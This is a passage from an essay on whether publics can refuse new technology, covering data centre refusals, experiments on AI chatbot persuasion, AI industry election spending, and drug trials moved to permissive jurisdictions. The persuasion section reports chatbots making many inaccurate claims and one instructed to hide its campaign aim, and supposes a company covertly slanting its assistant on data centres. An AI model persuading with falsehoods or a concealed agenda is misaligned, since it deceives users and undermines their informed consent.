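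In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue, partly because of its water use. The developer switched to a design that needed much less water and went ahead outside the city, under the county's authority, where the city no longer had a say. The engineering change addressed one of the main objections, but opponents who also worried about power and secrecy kept fighting the project.

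Some objections can be resolved without new technology or a ban. Abbott complained that data centres had failed to answer a state survey about their water and power use. A company can disclose those figures, pay for its own grid connection and share its profits with the town. A better deal may persuade residents who object because they think they will bear the burdens while others get the benefits. But residents who think AI will take their jobs or put them in danger may become more opposed as the technology improves.

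### Delay and relocation

A developer usually needs only one place to agree. If each town refuses with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n towns all refuse is pⁿ. Ten towns that each have a 75 percent chance of refusing would all refuse only about 6 percent of the time, and fifty towns at 95 percent would all refuse about 8 percent of the time. Trying several places at once saves time but adds speculative requests to the queues that grid operators manage.

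Companies warn that strict states will lose investment. The operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push projects elsewhere. *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Coen, 2026) quotes a property lawyer who says "This market simply cannot be stopped". Both have an interest in discouraging moratoria, but their prediction is plausible for data centres that train AI models, which can be far from users. It is less plausible for a power plant that serves a particular region, and a finished plant like Shoreham cannot be moved.

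Refusals still slow the industry if the remaining sites are worse or too few. Suppose computing capacity would otherwise double every D years, and refusals permanently remove a fraction f of it. Capacity then reaches any given level later by

Delay = D × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Losing a fifth of capacity delays growth by about a third of a doubling time, losing half delays it by one doubling time, and losing three quarters delays it by two. If capacity doubled every year, even losing three quarters would set it back by only two years. Refusals would have a larger effect if losing sites also lowered the growth rate, for example by cutting the income that pays for new data centres.

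Existing data centres can gain from local limits. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state laws often protect approved projects, and that operating sites may earn higher rents as new ones become harder to build. The limits may therefore do the least harm to the companies that have already built the most.

Companies can relocate within the country only while refusals stay local. Under a national moratorium, they would have to wait or build abroad. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 candidates who won seats in Congress in November after supporting a federal moratorium. That is far short of a majority, since the House alone has 435 members, and a president who opposed the moratorium could veto it.

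## AI persuasion and industry lobbying

Voters who refuse a data centre this year can accept one next year. AI companies can encourage this by using AI to persuade the public or by spending money to elect lawmakers who favour the industry. If either worked well enough, people would still make the decision, but they would no longer slow the technology down.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

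*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models and rated it again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, averaged across versions of the experiment, raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

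Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before real elections. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland, perhaps because voters there had weaker opinions of the candidates. David Rand, a senior author, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries changed the vote they said they would cast. He told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but substantially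 bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The researchers also recruited the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 online workers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

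| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters still lost to the AI after the coaching, which let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, although their firm had collected money for that charity for seven years.

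Earlier research was less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, and wide variation between studies. The 2026 experiments are better evidence about current systems because they used newer models and skilled opponents. But everyone in those experiments typed to strangers, so a canvasser at the door, or a friend, might still do better than a chatbot.

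### Many claims, not all of them true

AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. When Lin's team stopped the chatbots from citing facts, their persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland.

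Speed gives AI an advantage in persuasion. The debaters in the 2026 study took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

Personal information about the listener helped much less than many people had feared, adding less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Training with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Hackenburg's team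 also built a second model to choose the most promising of at least twelve possible replies. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A government therefore could not prevent AI persuasion just by supervising the few companies with the largest models.

Sending more text will not help for long, because people have to read it. Six or seven replies of 294 words total about 1,900 words, which take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted fourteen minutes. Further gains would have to come from better arguments or more conversations.

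The extra claims are often less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, the average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. The most persuasive versions contained 22, 30 percent of them inaccurate, so false claims rose from about one per conversation to between six and seven. The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. An honest AI might therefore persuade nearly as well, but a company that trained a model only to win arguments would probably get a less honest one. Listeners would rarely notice, since in the 2026 study the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

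### Outside the laboratory

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third remained in the American voter study. When Hackenburg's team resurveyed the 2026 study's participants five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

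A campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot, whereas researchers pay them to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested this with advertisements on Facebook's parent company, Meta. One offered people a dollar to chat about politics. It reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages, fewer than one in a hundred. The researchers assumed that each conversation had a one in twenty chance of changing somebody's view, the effect they had measured about five weeks after the conversations in their survey experiment. This gives

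Votes gained = people reached × share who talk × share persuaded

Reaching 130 million American adults would then gain about 57,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. The comparison strongly favors chatbots because it assumes that they work as well outside the laboratory as inside it, while advertisements keep only 1 percent of their laboratory effect. Twelve experts surveyed by the researchers gave a median estimate of 14 percent for advertisements, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per vote. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer models directly with campaign advertisements and describes AI as a powerful alternative, but even a more persuasive chatbot can influence only the people who talk to it.

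Companies that run popular AI assistants don't have this problem. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company could go further and make its assistant describe data centres, or a bill the company liked, slightly more favourably whenever a user asked about them. None of these studies shows a company doing so. This would threaten public consent more seriously than a campaign chatbot, because users go to an assistant for help and would not expect it to take a side.

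### When agreement still counts as consent

Persuading someone with reasons means giving her considerations relevant to the decision that she can check and reject. Manipulation bypasses her judgement, for example by deceiving her, exploiting a weakness or hiding the purpose of the conversation. People and machines can do either. A chatbot that accurately explains a reactor's safety record treats a voter with more respect than a canvasser who lies about it.

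In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested what happens when people know a chatbot's purpose. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign and was instructed to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
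| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98 percent of participants realised they were talking to a machine anyway. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with AI, but not to disclose that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

One test of genuine consent is whether it would survive the person learning how it was obtained. About half of the shift in this experiment survived. The other half was not necessarily manipulation, because someone who knows that a campaign wants her support may also dismiss true claims. The notice revealed the aim, the method and the order to conceal the aim together, so the experiment cannot show which of these reduced the shift. Persuasion can work even when people know about it. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)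 points out that participants in Lin's voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

It also matters why a large number of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little weight, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that answers a particular voter's worry. In either case, the voter is responding to reasons. But voters may instead take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, and hardly weigh the claims themselves. The 2026 study could not distinguish between these explanations. At two minutes per claim, checking 37 claims would take more than an hour, so in practice most people would have to trust the chatbot.

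Public decisions need a looser standard than consent to a drug trial, since candidates have always exaggerated and no election would be valid if every voter had to be well informed. It seems reasonable to treat a vote as consent if the main claims were true, voters could find out who was behind them, and opponents had a fair chance to answer. Voters should also be able to change their minds, which is hard to guarantee when they are approving a building. If a chatbot persuades a town to approve a data centre and the effect fades within ten months, construction may already have begun.

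### Political spending in 2026

Lobbying can change who writes the laws without changing public opinion. Most of the AI industry's election money in 2026 went through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It copied a committee that cryptocurrency companies had used to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). One branch supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a nonprofit arm can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. The network wants a national framework for AI instead of laws that vary by state, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*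 reports. Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter oversight but also depends on an AI company. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million Public First had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives most of the figures below.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
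|---|---|---|
| Leading donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June, although Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one. The result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted his law, because some of the advertisements against him attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir and Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. Voters who turned against Bores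 for that reason did not consent to weaker rules for AI.

Win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its candidates lost most of their competitive races, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. In South Carolina, Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points. But Republicans did badly across the country, so her defeat does not necessarily reflect voters' views on AI.

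Both networks concentrated on primaries, where turnout is low and many voters have never heard of the candidates. An analysis of election filings cited by HR NEWS found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future told reporters that money does more in primaries to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. The network's spending may also have kept some lawmakers from proposing rules. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, accused the network of trying to intimidate them. Election results cannot show whether lawmakers dropped bills as a result.

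### Laws and opinion against the industry

Companies did not stop AI regulation in California or New York, but both states ended up with weaker rules than their legislatures had first passed. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety precautions for the most expensive AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener, mostly about disclosure, which Anthropic had endorsed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after changes that included cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

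Lobbying failed more completely in Washington in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Several technology companies had supported the ban. In November 2026, Wiener won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, and so did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. The House will therefore include two people who helped write such laws as the fight over whether federal rules should override them continues.

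Public opinion also moved against the industry as chatbots became part of everyday life. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio used unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. In September, Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network.

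This opposition may be widespread but not strong. HR NEWS notes that before the election voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The exit poll may overstate how much AI and data centres mattered to voters, because it asked about them by name. People can dislike AI and still vote mainly on prices or immigration, which gives lobbyists room to influence the details of a law.

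The industry's opponents can use AI persuasion too. Campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and in the experiments AI persuaded people toward both left-wing and right-wing positions. Each participant heard only one side, so the studies do not show what happens when two chatbots compete for the same voter. If the two were equally persuasive, the side that reached more people would gain. For example, if 10 percent of voters talked to an industry chatbot and 4 percent to an opposing one, and each chatbot persuaded one in twenty of them, the industry would gain a net 0.3 percent of voters, compared with 0.5 percent if unopposed.

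The industry could also damage its own case. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who learned the chatbot's purpose were more willing to punish the campaign behind it. If an AI company used AI to persuade a town to accept a data centre, opponents might use that as their best argument against it.

### Close votes and large majorities

AI persuasion could more easily reverse a vote against a project when the majority is small. In the 2026 study, 48 percent of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI. At that rate, a chatbot would have had to talk with almost nine in ten of the people who voted for Monterey Park's data centre ban to defeat it. Austria's vote against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant was so close that talking with 2 percent of opponents would have been enough to reverse it. Both figures are too low for a real campaign, because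 the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to persuade people, and the researchers measured opinion immediately after the conversations.

Large, well-informed majorities can probably still block a project, at least against persuasion by today's AI. Refusals are less secure when a vote is close, when few people know the subject, or when officials settle the details after the public has stopped paying attention. Lobbying favours the industry in that last case, because companies can afford to follow a bill for years. AI could help either side in a close vote, so it makes the result harder to predict but doesn't clearly weaken the public's power to refuse.

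That judgement would change if companies began to slant the assistants people use every day. Researchers could detect a constant bias by asking an assistant the same question thousands of times, but a bias that appeared only for undecided voters in one town, during the week before a vote, would be much harder to find.

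## Trials and treatments that move to permissive jurisdictions

A company that cannot win over voters or regulators in one place can move its work to another where the rules permit it or demand less. This is called jurisdictional arbitrage. The developer of Tucson's Project Blue did it by building outside the city limits. In medicine, moving speeds up innovation only if the company can avoid the requirement and still use the result where most of its customers live.

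### First trials in Australia

Before an American company gives a new drug to its first volunteer, it must send the FDA an application with animal results, manufacturing data and a trial plan. In Australia it usually just notifies the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which does not evaluate trial data at that point, according to TGA's *Clinical trial notification (CTN) scheme*. An ethics committee reviews the science, weighs the risks, approves the plan and monitors the trial, and the hospital or institute gives final approval, according to TGA's *Clinical trials*. The riskiest class of biological treatments still needs TGA approval, though TGA's *Review of the Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme* lists exceptions, such as a product that a comparable foreign regulator has cleared for a similar trial. So people still decide whether a trial may start, but they sit on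 a local committee that can meet the company every week.

IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) estimates that a typical company takes about 26.5 months to go from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose in the United States, compared with 19 months in Australia. Most of the difference comes from manufacturing tests and documents, which American companies often prepare in more detail than the rules require because they fear the FDA will object. The FDA's review explains little of the gap because it takes only 30 days. The estimates rest largely on interviews with executives and investors, who would benefit from lighter rules.

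For a company that spends two million dollars a month, 7.5 months are worth 15 million dollars, more than twice the cost of the most expensive first trial in IFP's range. Australia also refunds 43.5 percent of research spending to biotech companies without revenue, but any country with strict rules could offer the same subsidy.

Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006, and IFP found no evidence that they were less safe than American ones. Serious harm is so rare in early trials that a small difference in safety could have gone unnoticed. North American biotech companies now sponsor 42 percent of Australia's phase 1 cancer trials.

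Saving 7.5 months matters little to a drug that needs a decade of testing, but it matters more when each design depends on the results of the last trial, because the saving recurs every round. If each round took the preparation time before the first dose plus a one-year trial, twenty years would allow about six rounds in the United States and between seven and eight in Australia. General AI would shrink this advantage, because it could do much of the manufacturing work and paperwork that now makes the American route slower.

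### Trials in Chinese hospitals

China registered more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, 39 percent of the world's total, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services. Companies there can choose between two routes to a first trial.

To run a clinical trial in China, a company ordinarily applies to the national drug regulator and may start if it hears no objection within 60 working days. In 2025 the regulator added a 30-day route for selected drugs. CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025) explains that a company using this route must promise to start its trial within 12 weeks, and that the trial counts as started when the first Chinese participant signs the consent form. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) cites an average of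 380 days in the United States and 220 in China between a company's first request for advice and permission to start a trial. The company's own preparation takes up much of that time.

The other route is an investigator-initiated trial, in which a doctor at a hospital can test a gene or cell therapy with approval from the hospital's own committees instead of the drug regulator. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Gene and cell therapies in China*, found that developers often run such a trial before applying to the regulator. The number of registered trials in China without company funding, a broader group that includes trials of ordinary treatments, rose from 520 in 2012 to 1,673 in 2021, according to *Challenges of Investigator-initiated Clinical Trials to Support the New Drug Development*.

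The Belgian company EsoBiotec used a hospital in Wuhan to test a treatment that reprograms immune cells inside the patient's body to attack a blood cancer. Data from a single patient prompted AstraZeneca to buy EsoBiotec for 425 million dollars, plus up to 575 million later, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cell therapy biotech shares first clinical data for in vivo CAR-T*. The first four patients in the published results all improved, and in two the cancer disappeared completely, but three had severe immune reactions.

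*Three deaths in China shake trust in the country's speedy clinical trial* (Cross, 2026) reported in August that three people had died in investigator-initiated trials of cell and gene therapies. The deaths alone do not show that hospital committees are too lenient, since Jesse Gelsinger, an American teenager, died in 1999 in a gene therapy trial that the FDA had allowed. But Fierce Pharma also described poor public disclosure, which is a more serious criticism of the system. If a hospital does not disclose a death, researchers elsewhere may repeat the mistake, and their volunteers cannot know the risk they are accepting.

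China had already tightened the rules. Since 1 May 2026, only top-ranked hospitals may run such trials. They must file each one with the National Health Commission within five working days after their committees review it, and suspend it if a participant suffers serious harm. *Key Takeaways on China's Regulations on the Clinical Study and Clinical Translation* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the commission can halt a trial it considers too risky. The same regulations also created a quicker way to sell treatments. BioPharma Dive reports that, with the commission's approval, a hospital may charge patients for a new therapy that has shown safety and early signs of benefit, without the usual three phases of trials.

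### Gene therapy in Próspera

Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies follow the regulations of an approved foreign country or propose their own. Minicircle, an American start-up, went to Roatán to test a gene therapy without asking the FDA. The therapy, which the company hopes will slow ageing, is a small ring of DNA with the gene for follistatin, a protein that promotes muscle growth.

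The trial enrolled 43 people and ran from August 2022 to August 2023, according to a copy of its registry entry, *Safety and Efficacy of an Injectable Follistatin Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans*. Entry criteria included "openness to morphological change". According to MedPath, staff watched participants briefly after the injection and took blood three months later, and participants could report side effects through an online form. Even if nobody suffered serious harm, a trial of this size can establish only that the true rate of serious harm is below about 7 percent (by the rule of 3/n). Without a control group, the trial could not show whether the therapy made anyone stronger. Minicircle avoided years of larger trials and lacks the evidence they would have produced, but it has sold the treatment for about 25,000 dollars.

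The zone may not last. Honduras' Congress repealed the law behind it in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared all such zones unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera's parent company argues that treaties and earlier guarantees protect its investment, and is claiming almost $11 billion, about a third of Honduras' yearly output, before a World Bank tribunal. In February 2025, the tribunal ruled that the company did not have to go through the Honduran courts first. Nasry Asfura, whose party created the zones, became president in January 2026. His presidency improves Próspera's prospects but does not overturn the Supreme Court's ruling.

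Clinical Trials Finder's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy* lists a second Minicircle trial, which began in December 2025 with 30 planned participants and no placebo. The clinic group that hosted the first trial is also helping another company test a follistatin therapy in 12 people, according to Decentrialz's *CALM-AF-AI*. Trials this small may detect a large effect on muscle, but an anti-ageing therapy needs decades of follow-up, which is hard to promise in a zone whose legal existence is in doubt.

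### Montana's experimental treatment centres

American states cannot approve drugs, but they license doctors and clinics. In May 2025 Montana passed a law that lets the state license experimental treatment centres, which may sell patients drugs that have completed only a phase 1 trial. Since 2018 a federal "right to try" law has let patients with life-threatening diseases ask for such drugs when they have no other options. Montana's law does not require the patient to be dying. Each centre must spend 2 percent of its yearly profit on helping residents of the state get treatment.

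A patient could get a drug years before its last trial ends, but the drug probably wouldn't work. If 60 of every 100 drugs passed phase 1 and regulators eventually approved 12 of those 60, four in five of the drugs eligible in Montana would never be approved. Early sale can also draw volunteers away from the remaining trials, as an authorised vaccine does.

Federal law is the main obstacle for Montana's experimental treatment centres. It generally forbids companies to ship an unapproved drug across state lines outside an authorised trial, and most drugs contain ingredients from outside Montana. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the FDA's authority even over a California clinic that made treatments from patients' own fat tissue. Montana's centres therefore depend on federal officials choosing not to enforce the law, as cannabis shops do. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary,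 said in 2025 that people should be free to take experimental drugs, but a later secretary could disagree. Few manufacturers have supplied drugs under the federal right-to-try law, partly because a death outside a trial could complicate their application to the FDA.

### Edited embryos

Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering an application for such a trial. A company that found a willing country could run a trial that is impossible at home, as well as save time.

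In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already keep a father from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the girls had little to gain. Chinese guidelines prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos but set no criminal penalty, and official investigators found that He Jiankui had used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court also confirmed the birth of a third edited child.

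China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021. Gu and colleagues note that the regulations of May 2026 explicitly cover studies in which researchers alter embryos and then implant them. This puts the work under the health commission's supervision but does not legalise it.

Some American investors are nonetheless interested in embryo editing. In 2025 the start-up Preventive raised 30 million dollars to study it, and another, Manhattan Genomics, announced similar plans. Both said they would begin with laboratory research. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at places where the company might work legally, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive's backers hope to prevent serious inherited disease. For most couples, though, clinics can already test several embryos and implant a healthy one, so editing would mainly help the rare couples who cannot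 produce a healthy embryo.

### Foreign data and large markets

A drug company that runs its trials abroad usually still wants to sell in the United States, which accounts for more than 40 percent of the world's spending on medicines. The FDA can approve a drug on foreign data alone if the results apply to American patients and medical practice, the investigators are competent and the agency can verify the data.

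In March 2022, the FDA refused to approve the lung cancer drug sintilimab, although the American company Eli Lilly had promised to charge less for it than its competitors charged for theirs. Lilly and its Chinese partner, Innovent, had tested the drug in about 400 patients, all in China, and the FDA doubted that the results would hold for a more varied American population. It also objected that the trial had compared the drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American patients could by then get a similar immune therapy as standard treatment, and that the trial's main measure was the time until the cancer grew, not survival. In February, the agency's advisers had voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run another trial first.

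That same February the FDA approved Carvykti, a treatment made from a patient's own immune cells. Doctors in China, where the rules are more permissive, first gave it to patients in an investigator-initiated trial, according to ChinaTalk's *Clinical Trial Abundance, Made in China*. The FDA still decided what further proof the companies needed, and it based its approval on their later trial of 97 patients in the United States.

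The FDA does not reject evidence just because it is foreign. Cooley cites a 2010 government report that found that 80 percent of applications to sell a drug contained foreign data. In 2023 the agency approved the Chinese drug toripalimab for a cancer of the nose and throat based on trials in Asia. The disease is rare in the United States, and American patients had no approved drug for it.

Companies can also use foreign results to skip some US trials. OncLive's *Accelerating US Oncology Drug Development Using Chinese First-in-Human Data* describes how a first trial in China might let a company begin phase 2 in the United States without repeating phase 1. Vijay Kumar, who oversees the FDA's reviews of cell and gene therapies, doubts that first trials overseas bring a lasting benefit, according to Pink Sheet's *First-In-China Trials May Be 'Counterproductive' For Sponsors, US FDA CBER Official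 Says*. Kumar has an interest in saying so because his agency is trying to bring the trials back, but a company that saves months by starting overseas can easily lose them if it needs an extra trial later.

| Requirement | What happens when the trial moves |
|---|---|
| The participant's own consent | It stays the same |
| Time for the body to respond | It stays the same |
| Ethics review | Another committee does it |
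| A national regulator's permission to start | The company can often avoid it |
| Permission to sell in a large market | The company still needs it to sell there |

So lax rules can speed up discovery, while strict markets still control what companies sell in them. This control is weaker when the patient travels instead of the product. Someone who has a gene therapy in Próspera can fly home with the new DNA in her muscles, and parents could bring home an edited child without a drug regulator's approval. Strict markets would also lose some control if permissive countries became rich enough for sales there alone to cover the cost of development. China's quicker route to sale is a step in that direction. But HHS cites a projection that Chinese companies will develop 35 percent of the drugs the FDA approves by 2040, which suggests they will keep seeking American approval.

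### Poverty, weak oversight and chosen risk

A trial moved to a permissive jurisdiction still requires consent, but consent there can be easier to fake or harder to refuse. In 1996 Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children during a meningitis epidemic in Kano, Nigeria. Eleven of the 200 children in the trial died, and families later said that nobody had told them it was an experiment. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and in 2009 agreed to a $75 million settlement with Kano State. Where officials rarely inspect trials and families have no other doctor, a signed consent form is poor evidence that anyone understood the trial or felt free to refuse.

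Poverty can also limit a choice that the patient fully understands. A commercial treatment with modified immune cells costs a million yuan (about 140,000 dollars) or more in China, while patients paid 100,000 to 150,000 yuan in investigator-initiated trials, according to Caixin Global's *The Battle to Make Cancer's Living Drug Affordable* (2026). Someone with lymphoma might join such a trial only because she could not afford the approved version. Her decision may still be reasonable, and closing the trial would leave her worse off. The better remedy is free treatment, compensation for injuries and an independent doctor to explain the risks. China's new regulations forbid charging participants, which removes one source of pressure but may also reduce the number of trial places, because someone else now has to pay.

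Customers who can spend 25,000 dollars in Próspera are not acting out of poverty. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan argued in 2017 that adults have a right to take drugs that no regulator has approved, because the risk is to their own bodies. Societies already let people climb Everest, where about one climber in a hundred dies. Her argument is a good one against a total ban on early access, particularly for dying patients who cannot wait for the last trial.

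This argument is weaker as a defence of how these clinics work now. Nobody has measured the death rate for the gene therapies they sell, so customers cannot look it up as a climber can. A company that can sell before it has proof also has little reason to pay for a controlled trial that might show its product does nothing. A permissive zone could deal with much of this by requiring companies to publish every result, follow customers for years and insure them against injury. Customers would then know something about the risk they were taking, and other people would learn from the results.

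None of this covers embryo editing, where the main risk falls on a child. Defenders reply that no child consents to being conceived, and that parents already make serious medical decisions for their children. Both points are true, but parents normally accept a risky treatment because the child is already ill. An editing mistake could also pass to the child's descendants.

### Whether competition lowers standards

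The United States has begun to change its rules because of foreign competition. HHS presents its June 2026 plan as a response to countries that draw early trials away, and names Australia and China as the models to match. The FDA will tell companies which manufacturing data they can submit later, require fewer animal tests and consider making one ethics committee responsible for a trial run in many hospitals. HHS expects the lighter data requirements to save 6 to 12 months.

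According to the FDA, approved research institutions in its pilot programme help companies prepare their applications and give the agency an early assessment. The pilot accepted applications until 30 October. The idea comes from Australia's ethics committees, but the FDA keeps the final decision. IFP warns that the pilot could therefore just add another layer of review.

These reforms mostly remove work that did little to protect anyone, such as six months of stability tests for a drug that volunteers will take for a few weeks. They do not change the consent rules. China made its rules for hospital trials stricter. *China's new IIT rules expected to wipe out 'gray market'* (Sami, 2026) describes the change as tighter oversight that also gives these trials a firm legal basis. The two countries' rules for early trials have therefore moved closer together, which does not fit a race to the bottom.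 The American changes are too recent to have a safety record, and fewer animal tests could turn out to affect safety.

The danger is greater when countries compete over sales. Boyang Yang, an investor in longevity companies, told BioPharma Dive that he hopes China's new route will start an "arms race" between regulators to help biotech. Japan took a similar approach in 2014, when it began letting companies sell regenerative treatments on early evidence while they collected more. In 2024, two of the first products, a heart treatment and a gene therapy for blocked arteries, failed to win full approval. By then, patients had been paying for them for years, with help from public insurance.

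Competition may also improve the human part of trials. HHS cites a 2024 study that found fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients take part in a trial, although more than 70 percent are willing. The main obstacles are busy doctors, distant hospitals, narrow entry criteria and costs to patients. By removing these obstacles, a country could recruit many more volunteers without weakening anyone's right to refuse. HHS also wants to make it easier to pay participants. Covering travel and lost wages would let poorer patients join, but a large payment for a risky trial could put the same pressure on them that critics see in poorer countries.
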